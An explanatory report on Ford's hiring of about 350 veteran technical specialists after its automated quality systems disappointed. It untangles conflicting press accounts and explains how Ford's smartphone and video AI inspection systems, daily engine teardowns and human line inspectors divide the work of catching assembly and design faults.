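# Ford's veteran quality specialists and the AI inspection systems they help train

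## What Ford said in June 2026, and who the 350 specialists are

Over the past three years, Ford has added about 350 experienced engineers to look for faults in its vehicles before production starts. Ford calls them technical specialists, and their nickname inside the company is "gray beards". They became news in late June 2026, when two executives told reporters that Ford had come to rely on automated quality systems, including artificial intelligence (AI), with disappointing results. The specialists now teach younger engineers and, according to Ford, help train the AI tools.

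The executives spoke on a press call on Wednesday 24 June. The next day J.D. Power (2026), a market-research company, published its Initial Quality Study, an annual survey of problems that American owners report in a new car's first 90 days. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands, and its admission about AI was part of its explanation for this success. Bloomberg reported the admission on 25 June, and other outlets rewrote its story well into July. Ford also sent a written statement to the car website Motor1, which updated its article on 2 July.

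Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, made the more specific admission. Ghacham's *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (2026), an interview on Ford's website, describes Poon's job as covering the hardware that customers touch and feel in every Ford. Bloomberg's story, which also ran as TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, quotes Poon as saying that Ford "mistakenly" expected a high-quality product from introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had". Design requirements specify in writing what a part must do and withstand. Poon added that AI is only as good as the information used to train it, and that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

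Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, has run engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality as one organisation since 2023. He said more broadly that "we had been relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results Ford wanted.

In the quotes the press published, neither man named a system that fell short. This omission matters because Ford uses AI for several unrelated jobs. Rogelberg reported in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026) that Ford has more than 1,000 cameras on its assembly lines across 33 plants. Ford also runs more than 100,000 automated, AI-powered software tests, according to Mulach in *AI fumbles led Ford to re-hire senior engineers*. Poon's remark about design requirements doesn't fit either use very well. He seems to be describing tools that engineers use while designing the vehicle.

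The wording of that remark is uncertain. Mulach, relaying The Verge's account of the same call, quotes Poon as saying "adjusting the design requirements", where Bloomberg has "ingesting". In Bloomberg's version, Ford fed its existing requirements into a program and expected good designs to come out, whereas in The Verge's it changed the requirements. "Ingesting" fits better with the later point about training information, and most outlets printed it, though many of them were copying Bloomberg.

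Ford has only praised the cameras. A representative told Rogelberg that AI, along with deep technical expertise, was very important to the quality gains.

### Assembly faults, design faults and what they cost

Quality inspection in a car plant means checking that each vehicle is assembled as designed, with the right parts in the right places, bolts tight and connectors fully seated. Some checks happen at the station where an operator has just fitted the part, and others happen further down the line or on the finished vehicle. When a plant builds too many faulty vehicles, inspection can hold up production. Ford's redesigned Super Duty pickup had hundreds of quality defects in 2023, and the company had to slow production and hold finished trucks for manual inspection, at a cost of about $1 billion, according to Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026).

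An assembly fault is a mismatch between the vehicle and its design. Ford had a clear example in February 2026. Some of its 2.3-litre engines may have left the engine plant without a piston pin circlip, a small spring clip that stops the pin inside a piston from working its way out. The design was correct, but a person or machine had missed a step. Ford searched the engine plant's production records for affected vehicles and reported 210 Explorers to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Ford's *NEW VEHICLE DEMONSTRATION / DELIVERY HOLD* (2026), a notice to dealers dated 2 April, puts the count at 278 vehicles because it includes Mustangs with the same engine.

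A vehicle with a design fault matches its drawing, but the drawing is wrong. For example, a bracket might crack after 50,000 miles even though every operator fitted it perfectly. An inspector or camera that compares the car with its specification will pass that bracket every time. To find the fault, someone has to question the specification or test the part until it breaks.

The two kinds of fault can overlap. A connector that feels fully seated when it is only halfway in will repeatedly cause assembly faults, and the fix is a better connector. But the distinction matters to the Ford story because looking for faults before a part reaches the plant is a different job from checking cars on the line.

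Both kinds of fault cost the manufacturer money after the sale, mainly through warranty repairs and recalls. A warranty is the manufacturer's promise to fix the car for free during a set period. A recall is a campaign to repair a safety defect, or a breach of safety standards, in vehicles that customers already own. Rogelberg mentions one Ford charge of an estimated $570 million to deal with nearly 700,000 crossovers, or roughly $800 a vehicle. The missing clip affected a few hundred cars because the lapse lasted about ten days, whereas a design fault affects every car built to that design until somebody notices it.

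### Who the specialists are

Published descriptions of the group differ on its size, its name and where its members came from. Some of the confusion comes from Ford, whose press release of 25 June (Ford, 2026) refers to "roughly 300 veteran engineers" and does not mention AI. A web version posted the same day (Ford, 2026) repeats the 300 and mentions AI only in the form of camera systems for plant operators. Reporters added other variations. In *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, Stan (2026) says in the headline that Ford rehired all 350, but in the text that some were newly hired or promoted. Ford's fullest statement appeared in Rosenholtz's Motor1 article, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*.

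| Source and date | Number | Name for the group | Route into the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, press release, 25 June | roughly 300 | veteran engineers | hired |
| Bloomberg, in TTNews, 25 June | 350 | "quality inspectors" in the headline, engineers in the text | many former employees, others from suppliers |
| Stan, 26 June | 350 | engineers | rehired, newly hired or promoted |
| Ford spokesperson, in Rogelberg, 29 June | more than 350 | tech specialists | hired |
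| Ford statement, in Rosenholtz, 2 July | more than 350 | tech specialists | "internal promotions or new talent" |
| Carscoops, September | around 350 | technical specialists | from other carmakers and suppliers, or by promotion |

The figures of 300 and 350 probably don't conflict. Ford used 300 for people it "hired", in a passage about its Vehicle Engineering department, so the larger figure may include promoted staff or specialists in other departments. This is a guess, because Ford has not explained the difference. The smaller figure has often been repeated with claims that Ford never made about it. For example, Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, wrote that Ford had rehired "some 300" people, although Ford had said only that it hired them.

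The two statements from Ford's spokespeople are nearly identical. In the one Rogelberg printed, AI is only as good as the people using it, and "that's why" Ford has "hired" more than 350 specialists. In the one on Motor1, this is "one reason why" Ford has "added" them, through promotions or new talent. The Motor1 wording is more careful, and it shows that not all 350 are returning employees, because some were already working at Ford when they were promoted.

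Bloomberg reported that many of the 350 were former employees. Galhotra told reporters that "we brought back technical specialists", which could mean that Ford brought back the people or the role. Carscoops points out that the role was not a new idea at the company. He probably meant some of each. No one has published a breakdown, so the share of returners could be anything from a sizeable minority to a large majority.

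The word "inspectors" is wrong, and seems to have come from headline writers. TTNews ran Bloomberg's story with "Quality Inspectors" in the headline, while SupplyChainBrain ran almost identical text as *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*. Both versions call the people engineers or technical specialists throughout the text. Other writers then mixed the two terms. Brogang, writing for the Australian trade outlet GoAuto, wrote that Ford was taking on veteran engineers because its AI could not match the judgement of "experienced human inspectors".

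By Ford's account, the specialists are free of daily production schedules and run compulsory design reviews, meetings in which engineers look for ways a part could fail. Ford's description doesn't include the work of a line inspector, who checks vehicles or parts as they pass through a plant. Each specialist has a field; Samuel Matt, for example, works on things like the Explorer's tailgate. Poon told the trade paper Automotive News that Ford wanted experts in all its "key technology areas", people with "scars on their back". The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See* brought his remarks to a wider public.

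### Did Ford replace people with AI and then take them back?

By early July a simpler story was circulating that Ford had fired its quality staff, given their work to AI, seen quality collapse and begged them to return. On 1 July the Detroit television station Fox 2 ran Ziegler's *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (2026), whose summary said that Ford had hired the engineers "after laying them off for AI". On 6 July Black Enterprise ran Hill's *AI Fails To Rise To The Occasion* (2026) with a page title about 300 veterans "Replaced By AI". Tom's Guide headlined its article *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*.

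Poon's account is different. As Moore reports it, many of Ford's most experienced engineers retired or left before the company had built their decades of knowledge into its AI systems. Quartz, citing the BBC, and Mulach, citing The Verge, report much the same. In this account, the AI systems were worse because the engineers had already left.

The phrase "for whatever reason" does not explain why they left. Stan found Poon vague on this point, and "left" could mean a retirement, a better offer, a buyout or a dismissal. Ford has cut engineers and other office staff. A restructuring in 2019 under Jim Hackett, then the chief executive, removed 7,000 jobs, and both Carscoops and The Autopian trace the missing expertise to it. But the reasons Ford gave were about money and bureaucracy. It presented the cuts as a way to become more agile and flatten its management, and in an email to staff that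 The Autopian quotes from a Reuters report, Hackett complained of a 4.4 percent operating margin, about half of what he thought appropriate. Four years later his successor, Jim Farley, was hinting at more layoffs, again on grounds of efficiency. Bove's *Ford’s CEO is the new face of a more ‘efficient’ corporate America* (2023) reports the complaint that Ford needed 25 percent more engineers to do the same work.

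None of this coverage documents Ford laying anyone off to replace them with AI. The articles that claim it did give no number, date or department, and cite no former employee who says it happened to them. *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) cites Bloomberg as the source for the replacement, but Bloomberg's text makes no such claim. The closest it comes is a comment that Ford "found the machines couldn't replace experience", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a report that Ford had tried to do so.

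Bradley's chronology doesn't work either, because Ford had been adding specialists for about two years by the time of its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025. The article draws its account of the turn to AI from that call, on which Ford spoke of 900 AI-powered cameras, and presents the rehiring as a later correction. LaReau had already described Ford's wider quality campaign that July in *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (2025). The cameras and the specialists arrived during the same period, and Ford kept adding both. According to MENA TECH, Ford executives have also said the camera systems are meant to support workers rather than replace them, although a company would be likely to say that in any case.

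A milder version of the popular story could still be true. Ford may have let experienced people go more readily, or replaced them more slowly, because managers trusted the automated systems to do their work. Galhotra's "relying more and more" and Poon's regret about neglected experience would both fit that account. It would be a kind of substitution, even if no layoff was formally attributed to AI. Nobody has shown that this happened, but further reporting might support it.

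Motor1's article shows how the story grew as it was retold. Rosenholtz wrote only that Ford "may have" rehired employees it had let go in favour of AI. A few lines later, the article says Ford brought people back "temporarily to train their own replacements", a claim that appears in nothing Ford has published. It also says Farley credited the rehired engineers with saving hundreds of millions of dollars, but in the Bloomberg television interview, as SupplyChainBrain quotes it, he was talking about falling warranty and recall costs.

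The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm done by AI, and a program writes the summaries and assigns the labels. The summary for the entry *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* goes a step further than the earlier accounts. It opens by stating flatly that Ford "replaced experienced engineers with AI-driven quality control and diagnostic systems", then mentions 94 recalls and "safety incidents".

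Eleven news articles about the same announcement appear beneath the summary. The program labelled seven of them "AI Incident", meaning that an AI system had caused actual harm, and four "Complementary Information", meaning an update with no new harm. Bloomberg's reporting received both labels. For the "Quality Inspectors" headline, the program found that the AI's shortcomings "did not directly or indirectly cause any harm", but for a Bloomberg Law headline about "'Gray Beard' Inspectors", it found that the AI had malfunctioned and had indirectly caused economic losses and quality problems.

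The injuries in the entry seem to come from fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, which helps steer cars on the road and plays no part in inspecting them at the factory. The program's note on one of the eleven articles, Gadget Review's "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers, Let AI Take Over, Then Brought Them Back", refers to these crashes. The monitor still lists physical injury among the harm types for the whole entry, which it rates as an AI incident. The page carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD.

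## How Ford's camera systems inspect a vehicle on the line

The smartphone cameras that Ford praised in June 2026 belong to its Mobile AI Vision System, or MAIVS. Walter LaPlante, a supervisor in Ford's stamping engineering group, led the small team that created it. They wanted something light and mobile that didn't need a large robot, according to Popular Science's June 2024 profile *The father-son duo changing the world of automotive engineering at Ford*. They settled on a phone that photographs one particular part and sends the operator a pass or a fail. Ford's second system, AiTriz, uses live video at far fewer stations.

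### One check, from photograph to repair

In June 2026, Jason Barger, who manages Ford's factory vision systems, and Ed Neubecker of IBM explained how MAIVS handles a fault such as an electrical connector that an operator has not pushed fully into its socket. They spoke at AutoTech, a Michigan industry conference, and the trade publication WardsAuto (2026) reported on their talk.

Before the phone takes a picture, the station identifies the vehicle by its VIN, the serial number unique to each vehicle, and establishes which version it is. Without this step, the verdict would often be meaningless, because neighbouring vehicles on a line can need different parts, and a badge that is correct on one may be wrong on the next. On a 2025 tour of Ford's Kentucky Truck Plant, WardsAuto found that an Expedition SUV might come down the line ahead of a Lincoln Navigator and then a Super Duty pickup. Vehicles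 of the same model can also differ. In an article about its plant in Hangzhou, China, Ford (2026) counts more than 300 configurations of the Lincoln Nautilus.

The phone then photographs the area where the connector should be. The phone usually sits on a fixed mount, which MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* (2025) describes as a 3D-printed stand. It can take the picture automatically as the vehicle moves past, or when a visual trigger such as a barcode appears. In a confined space, a worker can take the photo by hand. LaPlante also described a robot that carries the camera inside the vehicle.

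The inspection model, which Ford trained on pictures of good and bad assemblies, classifies the new picture as a pass or a fail. In Hangzhou this takes less than two seconds. The phone sends the result to the plant's error-proofing software, which keeps a vehicle with an open fault from moving on and can stop the line.

If the connector fails the inspection, the operator receives an alert and pushes it fully into place. The fault also goes into Ford's Quality Operating System, where it stays open until a process coach, Ford's term for a production supervisor, closes it and clears the vehicle for release. If the operator can't finish the repair in time, team leaders at the Kentucky plant can stop the line, according to Warren McWilliams, a process engineer there.

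A half-seated connector takes about a second to fix if someone catches it early. Barger argued for catching it then because the same connector may need several hours of heavy repair if nobody notices it until the end of the line. By that point, workers have installed the carpet and seats, and someone has to remove them. A half-seated connector can also pass the final electrical test and come loose months later, leaving the owner to discover the fault.

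Some MAIVS stations inspect parts kits, the sets of components on their way to an assembly station, rather than whole vehicles. They photograph the kits and hold any incorrect one until somebody fixes it, according to a Detroit News story that The Bulletin also ran as *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality* (2024).

### The IBM software inside MAIVS

MAIVS runs on IBM's image-recognition software, Maximo Visual Inspection, a commercial product that other manufacturers also use. According to IBM's *Asset inspection with Maximo Application Suite*, engineers can set up and train an inspection without writing code.

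Engineers train the product's inspection model on a central server, which then sends the finished model to devices on the factory floor. In its product description, IBM lists two kinds of device software. The Edge version runs on a computer at the inspection point and can serve several cameras, while the Mobile version is an app for an iPhone or iPad. MAIVS uses the app, according to *Mobile Artificial Intelligence Vision System* (LaPlante, 2022), the summary of a talk at Automate, a factory automation trade show.

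The app can use two types of model, according to IBM's listing in Apple's App Store. An image classification model assigns the whole picture to a category, such as "connector fully seated". An object detection model finds particular items in the picture and marks where they are. With object detection, the engineers also need a rule that turns the result into a pass or fail. For example, if a hose should have two clamps and the model finds only one, the result is a fail.

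The phone exchanges messages with the rest of the plant through MQTT, a standard that lets machines send each other very short messages over a network. In IBM's *Example*, a set of instructions for an earlier version of the software, an outside system sends the mounted phone a date, a reference and a trigger, and the phone sends back PASS or FAIL.

Published accounts disagree on where the picture is analyzed. In Ford's Hangzhou article and Barger and Neubecker's talk, the model runs on the phone. But a Ford engineer told visitors to the Kentucky plant that the phone sends its picture to a computer, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *Plant tour reveals Ford quality improving, work to be done* (2025). Both could be right, because IBM's app supports either arrangement and Ford may well use different ones in different plants. A model on the phone keeps working when the network fails and avoids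 the delay of sending a picture elsewhere, but a server can run a larger model.

Ford developed only the parts of MAIVS around IBM's software, although MENA TECH calls the system "internally developed". Ford's work was mostly connecting the phones to the plant. Taylor Shelby, a colleague of LaPlante's, told Popular Science that the real achievement was getting an outside system to work with the plant's existing ones. She was discussing the Henry Ford Technology Award, an internal prize that LaPlante's team won for MAIVS. Ford gave IBM a separate prize for the software in December 2021. The two companies are still extending the arrangement, and in August 2026 IBM announced that it was helping Changan Ford, a joint venture in China, build a self-service platform for AI visual inspection (IBM, 2026).

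Phones are also cheap. In Hangzhou, a conventional industrial vision station needed servers, special lighting and graphics processors, and could cost more than 150,000 yuan. A MAIVS station costs about 30,000 yuan, and engineers can install one in two weeks instead of four months. Ford says MAIVS saves the plant more than 3 million yuan a year. These are the company's own figures from a promotional article, but if they are accurate, the fivefold price difference would largely explain how Ford added hundreds of stations in a few years.

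### AiTriz and live video

Ford introduced AiTriz in December 2024 and named it after its developer in Spain, Beatriz García Colado. It analyses a continuous video stream and can detect a part about a millimetre out of place, which may be the only difference between a locked connector and one that is nearly locked. MVPro Media's *From Recall Crisis to Vision-Driven Precision* adds that AiTriz looks for misaligned brackets as well as badly seated parts, and can detect deviations of less than a millimetre. The article gives no source for its technical details.

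For the operator, an AiTriz check works much like a MAIVS check. The camera watches the assembly point, the model flags a misalignment, and the operator corrects it before later parts cover it. The Dearborn Truck Plant builds more than 300,000 F-150 pickups a year. Patrick Fry, an engineering manager there, said that workers used to find many electrical faults only at the final inspection. They then often had to remove seats or floor mats to reach the faults.

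Video is more reliable than a single photo when something blocks the view. If a worker walks between a phone and a truck just as the phone takes its picture, the picture won't show the connector the model is meant to check. A video camera recording 30 frames a second captures 90 frames of a truck that is in view for three seconds, and a worker who blocks the camera for one of those seconds spoils only 30 of them.

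Metal parts can also block the camera's view and, unlike people, they stay fixed to the truck. But the truck is moving, so the camera's angle on it changes from frame to frame. A bracket that hides a connector at one moment may leave it in plain view half a second later. Glare that covers the edge of a part may also move off it. Video can't help if the part stays hidden the whole time it is in front of the camera.

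Ford hasn't published how AiTriz combines its frames. Such systems commonly judge each frame separately, discard those in which the part isn't visible, and report a result only when several frames give the same one. This takes far more computing than judging one photograph. MENA TECH counted 35 AiTriz stations in 2025, compared with about 700 for MAIVS. The extra computing may partly explain the gap, although AiTriz was also several years newer.

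### What the cameras can check, and what they can't see

Most of the checks Ford has described test whether the right part is present and properly attached. In a statement to Rogelberg, Ford gave hose and electrical connections as examples. Barger and Neubecker added door panel components and wire routing. The systems also check whether a vehicle has the correct interior trim, which is easy to get wrong on a model with many versions.

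The longest list of faults comes from *Ford introduces artificial intelligence for quality control*, a brief article that relays a report by the Russian site Motor.ru. According to the article, the system recognises 463 types of fault, including warped body panels, missing door latches and missing or badly fitted nameplates. This second-hand figure is probably the total for all the stations, since a phone pointed at a hose can't also check nameplates.

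Even a visible fault can be hard to photograph. On a motor line at Ford China, glare from shiny copper pins often kept standard cameras from getting a clear image. Engineers added red lighting to increase the contrast, and the share of parts that got through the first time rose from 50 to 98 percent. The pins presumably hadn't changed, so most of the earlier failures must have been good parts that the camera couldn't read.

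A camera also can't detect a fault that leaves the surface unchanged. A loose bolt can look exactly like a tight one, and a clip made from a weak batch of plastic looks like any other until it snaps. In June 2025 Ford recalled some Expeditions and Navigators because a supplier had made their passenger air bags incorrectly. Ford builds both models in Kentucky, where it had just installed many more cameras. A phone on the assembly line could show that the air bag was there and plugged in, but the fault was inside a part that arrived already assembled.

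A camera also has to inspect a part at the right point in assembly. The piston clip missing from some of Ford's 2.3-litre engines in February 2026 would have been visible only while the piston was still exposed, before the engine was closed. A camera could have caught the defect only if it had been installed at that step.

Cameras can't detect software errors either, for a similar reason. A photograph can show that a control unit is in place but can't show the program inside it, so Ford tests software separately. Squeaks and rattles also need a different check. In Kentucky, one of 20 trained drivers takes each vehicle over rough surfaces on a track beside the plant and listens for them.

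The cameras also miss design faults, and adding more cameras would not help, because the pictures of correct assemblies that Ford uses to train the model contain the same faults.

### When the cameras arrived, and how many there are

LaPlante presented MAIVS at Automate in 2022, so the January 2024 launch date given in several 2025 accounts, including MENA TECH's, can't be right. The system's origins are earlier, probably in 2020, when Ford and IBM began their partnership. Popular Science also points to that year, placing LaPlante's award seventeen years after his father won the same prize in 2003. The first trial took place in Chicago.

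Ford told the Detroit News that MAIVS performed more than 60 million inspections in 2023. The Kentucky Truck Plant had 20 of the machines that year and more than 100 when it launched the new Expedition in April 2025, according to Autobody News' *Ford Invests $500M in Kentucky Plant for New 2025 Expedition Production*. This increase is consistent with *Built for America* (Weborg, 2025), an article on a Ford website, which says the launch used six times as many AI-powered inspection tools as the previous one.

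Ford's Van Dyke transmission plant installed MAIVS in January 2024. Somebody may have mistaken that installation for the launch of the whole system. Ford may also have begun a wider North American rollout that month, but no account from the time describes one.

The published counts are harder to compare than they look, because some count phones and others count stations, and some cover only North America.

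| Date | Phones, cameras or stations | Plants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | close to 300 phones | 20 worldwide | Popular Science |
| September 2024 | more than 300 stations | about 20 worldwide | The Bulletin |
| 2025 | about 700 MAIVS stations and 35 AiTriz stations | North America, number of plants not given | MENA TECH |
| 2025, after the June recall | not given | 27 worldwide | WardsAuto |
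| Third-quarter results, 2025 | 900 AI-powered cameras | not given | Ford's earnings call |
| June 2026 | more than 1,000 workstations | 17 in North America | WardsAuto |
| June 2026 | more than 1,000 cameras | 33 worldwide | Rogelberg |

The number of stations roughly tripled in two years, and the number of plants rose from about 20 to 33.

The two counts from June 2026 seem inconsistent. If Ford had more than 1,000 workstations in North America alone, its 16 other plants should bring the worldwide total well above that. "More than 1,000" would still be true, but it would be odd for a company to understate its own camera count that way. More likely, somebody applied the worldwide figure to North America. Barger also mentioned 40 new systems in Michigan in 2026, so the count was still rising.

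### The oil-pump seals at Van Dyke

The best public evidence that MAIVS catches real faults comes from the Van Dyke Electric Powertrain Center in Sterling Heights, Michigan, which makes transmissions and electric motors. Some of its motors for hybrid vehicles depend on an electric oil pump for cooling, and the pump has round rubber seals that the plant calls squish tubes. In 2023, an average of 35 pumps with defective seals went into transmissions each month, with a high of 63 in June.

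The plant installed MAIVS in January 2024. The Bulletin gives the number of rejected pumps month by month:

| Month | Rejected pumps |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 26 |
| January 2024 | 17 |
| February 2024 | 13 |
| March 2024 | 0 |

The number then stayed at zero through the spring and summer. Later accounts simplified the case. The article based on Motor.ru, for example, gives an average of 40 faulty pumps a month and then none from April 2024.

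The monthly count of faulty pumps had already fallen from 63 in June to 26 in December, before MAIVS arrived, so something else at the plant was helping. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore gives the cameras slightly too much credit. Still, the later run of zeros is hard to attribute to luck, because a process that still produced ten faulty pumps a month would almost never have even one month without any. MAIVS probably accounts for most of the drop from 26 to zero, although the published account doesn't compare the station with a similar one that had no camera.

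It also doesn't show how the count got to zero. Operators may have kept fitting seals badly at the same rate while the camera caught every one, or they may have stopped making the mistake because they now heard about it within seconds. John Ward, who worked on the car industry for IBM, argued in an interview published by IBM that the software can train operators in this way, since they no longer learn of a forgotten part ten stations later. The number of flags at the Van Dyke station would show which happened, because it would fall only if operators were making fewer mistakes.

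Seals are also a favourable case because the camera had to check one small part for one known fault, at a station where engineers could choose the view. A connector under the dashboard of a moving truck is harder to inspect, so the Van Dyke result doesn't show how well MAIVS works as a whole.

### 150 million inspections and 400,000 flags

The figures for the whole system are much larger but much less informative. Ford says MAIVS has performed 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 quality issues, an average of one flag for every 375 inspections.

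Each inspection covers one part or one small area, so a vehicle goes through many of them. If each vehicle received 100 inspections on the line, a plant with the average flag rate would have about one flag for every four vehicles. Operators would therefore receive alerts fairly often during a shift, even though almost every inspection ends in a pass.

It isn't clear what period the 150 million inspections cover. In 2023, roughly 300 stations performed 60 million inspections, or about 200,000 each. At that pace, 1,000 stations would perform 200 million a year, so 150 million looks far too low for a worldwide total since 2020. The figure may cover only North America or a shorter period, or Ford may have changed what it counts as an inspection. The rate of one in 375 is still valid if the flags and inspections come from the same plants and months.

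But the rate doesn't measure how accurate the cameras are. Ford hasn't disclosed how many of the 400,000 flags were false alarms. The figures also leave out faulty parts that the model passed, because the system records those as ordinary passes. Ford described the flags as issues that a human worker may have missed, according to WardsAuto. It has published no test in which workers checked the same parts without the camera's help, so it's unclear how many of those issues they would have missed.

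The rate means little by itself. At the Hangzhou plant, MAIVS had inspected 840,000 components by February 2026 and intercepted nearly 100 potential defects, or about one in 8,400. That rate is about 22 times lower than the one Ford gave at AutoTech. The plant may assemble its vehicles more carefully, its cameras may check parts that seldom go wrong, or it may have left false alarms out of its count. Its cameras may also miss more defects.

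Ford probably has the data to narrow this down. IBM's software includes a dashboard that shows managers the number of inspections and defects at each station. To estimate how many defects the cameras miss, Ford would also have to run parts with known defects past them, or trace defects found later back to the stations that missed them. It has published no results of either kind.

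## How checking is divided between people and cameras

Ford's Kentucky Truck Plant in Louisville added both cameras and human inspectors. According to Weborg, Ford added 1,200 inspections, more than 200 inspectors and 72 technology tests for the launch of the redesigned 2025 Expedition, and used six times as many AI-powered inspection tools as at the previous Expedition launch. WardsAuto, which toured the plant, puts the number of new inspectors at 203, equal to roughly 2.5 percent of the plant's workforce of about 8,200 hourly workers.

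These are line inspectors, and no report counts them among the 350 technical specialists, despite the headlines that called the specialists "inspectors".

Ford published the launch figures on 30 April 2025, for the 2025 Expedition, and compared them with the last Expedition launch, presumably that of the previous generation. Some accounts misreport them. WardsAuto says they are for the "2026 Expedition" and compares them with the previous year's launch. Autobody News describes the 72 technology tests as 72 "finished vehicle audits". Ford hasn't explained what a technology test is, how many of the 1,200 inspections people carry out, or whether the extra inspectors stayed after the launch.

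### Who checks what in Kentucky

The first check happens at the assembly station, where a camera photographs a connection or a piece of trim. If the camera flags a fault, the operator who fitted the part corrects it.

Line inspectors check things that can't be judged from a photograph. Ford tests the new Expedition's split tailgate up to five times before a customer gets the vehicle. Inspectors check the tailgate's sensors, its alignment and how smoothly it moves. The tailgate lights and seatback charging ports were also new items on their list. Every vehicle then goes through Ford's Customer Product Audit, a 166-point checklist that inspectors complete with the vehicle both parked and moving.

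The last check is on the outdoor squeak-and-rattle track. According to Pickup Truck Talk, the track has stretches of very uneven pavement and cobblestones, and not every Ford plant has one. The test driver writes down any unwanted noise but doesn't repair anything. Ford's engineers can later pull the vehicle aside and look for the cause.

Engineers also deal with problems that recur from one vehicle to the next. An operator can push in a loose connector, but if the same connector comes loose on every tenth truck, somebody has to change the part or how the plant fits it. The engineer in charge of the Explorer told Pickup Truck Talk that the plant had phoned him about a concern just before their conversation, which it would not have done a few years earlier. He now works with engineering, manufacturing, design and marketing, which used to work in separate departments.

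### Who can overrule a camera

People can easily override a camera's pass. A pass means only that the camera detected no defect at that station, and any inspector further down the line can still reject the vehicle.

An operator apparently can't release a flagged vehicle alone, because the fault stays open until a supervisor, called a process coach, closes it. Ford hasn't disclosed whether the coach can close a fault as a false alarm without a repair, or has to look at the part first. It also hasn't said whether the system records faults closed as false alarms separately from repairs.

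In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which people confirm or override the AI's verdicts and a timeline shows every correction. They argue that knowing when people override the AI helps improve both the model and the workflow. They based the design on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers, including carmakers, but haven't tested it. At Ford, a count of dismissed flags would also give a first estimate of how many of the 400,000 issues that MAIVS flagged were false alarms.

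### The engines that Ford takes apart every day

In Ford's engine plants, software picks out engines that look unusual, and technicians take them apart to find out whether anything is wrong.

Ford used to dismantle an engine at each plant roughly once every three months, or when engineers suspected a problem. Now every engine plant takes one off the line and dismantles it each day, according to Carscoops' *Ford Now Destroys One New Engine A Day* (2026). The idea came from Ford's plant in Valencia, Spain, where workers were already doing this daily. Ford copied the practice elsewhere after finding that Valencia's engines ranked first in the company for quality. That was a reasonable decision, though something else the plant does could explain its ranking.

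The best-described example is the Essex Engine Plant in Ontario, Canada, which builds V8 engines for the Mustang, the F-150 and the Super Duty. Neil Wilson, the plant manager, said that AI systems monitor measurements at selected points on the line for "abnormalities in normal process control". If an engine may have a problem, the software shows a yellow or red flag and identifies the part for teardown workers to examine.

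WhichCar (2026) reports that the software can flag an engine even if every part is within its permitted limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hole may be up to 0.10 millimetres off centre and the drilling machine is normally off by 0.02. An engine with a hole 0.06 millimetres off centre would pass an ordinary inspection, but something about the machine has changed, and the next hundred engines may be worse.

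Manufacturers were watching for process drift long before AI. In the panel paper *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017), Colin Drury explains that looking for individual defects stops working once they are as rare as one in a million. Factories instead look for signs that a process has drifted, since drift makes defects more likely even if nobody has found one yet. Ford's software does the same with many more measurements.

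Technicians test the chosen engine and then inspect it piece by piece. They also analyse the oil for traces of metal, which can show that a bearing or gear is wearing too fast even though the engine runs well. If they find a fault, Ford holds the shipment until it has dealt with the problem, Poon told Ghacham. He said the tests are daily because a plant that tests an engine only once every three months builds a great many others in between.

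Poon described a similar use of AI to check the results of physical tests. Each test produces a trace, a curve of readings over time, and engineers may have to compare hundreds of complicated traces in a day. A person struggles to notice when one differs slightly from the rest, but software can compare it with many thousands of earlier traces. The engine and transmission teams then decide what to correct.

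Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day* reports one success, in which engineers found a badly installed piston circlip during a teardown and caught the fault within a few hundred vehicles. This is probably the fault that led to Ford's delivery hold on Explorers and Mustangs in early 2026, since the part and the number of vehicles both match. If so, the teardown kept the recall small but didn't stop faulty engines from reaching finished vehicles.

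One engine a day is a tiny sample. If one engine in 20 had a bad clip and Ford picked its daily engine at random, it would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding one within ten days. Choosing engines with unusual readings should improve those odds a lot, provided the fault affects something the software measures. If it doesn't, technicians may be less likely to find it than if they chose at random, because a bad engine with normal readings will seldom be picked. Dismantling a few randomly chosen engines as well would protect against this. Ford says it also sends engines to Essex for dismantling after pushing them to their limits on the track and in the laboratory, which gives mechanics another way to find weaknesses that the line measurements don't reveal.

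Ford says its warranty figures are already improving, and Motor1's *Ford Thinks It Has A Solution To Its Recall Problem* (2026) reports a "rapid decline" in claims. The figures cover vehicles with zero, one and three months in service, and Ford uses them to project problems over a vehicle's life. It is too early to tell from them whether the engines last longer, and Ford was changing many other things during the same period.

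### How many faults human inspectors miss

People miss far more faults than most engineers assume. The standard summary of research since the 1950s is *Visual inspection*, a 2012 review by Judi See, a human-factors researcher at Sandia National Laboratories. See's later summary of the results, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), reports that inspectors commonly make errors 20 to 30 percent of the time, and that they miss a fault more often than they reject a good part. No defect was detected by every inspector, and the same inspector may catch a defect one day and miss it the next.

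The 20 to 30 percent figure goes back to a 1975 book and applies to fairly complex inspections. For a very simple accept-or-reject decision, See, Drury and colleagues give a minimum error rate of one in a thousand. The error rate for checking a connector should fall somewhere in between. An inspector who can reach the connector can also tug on it, which a camera can't do.

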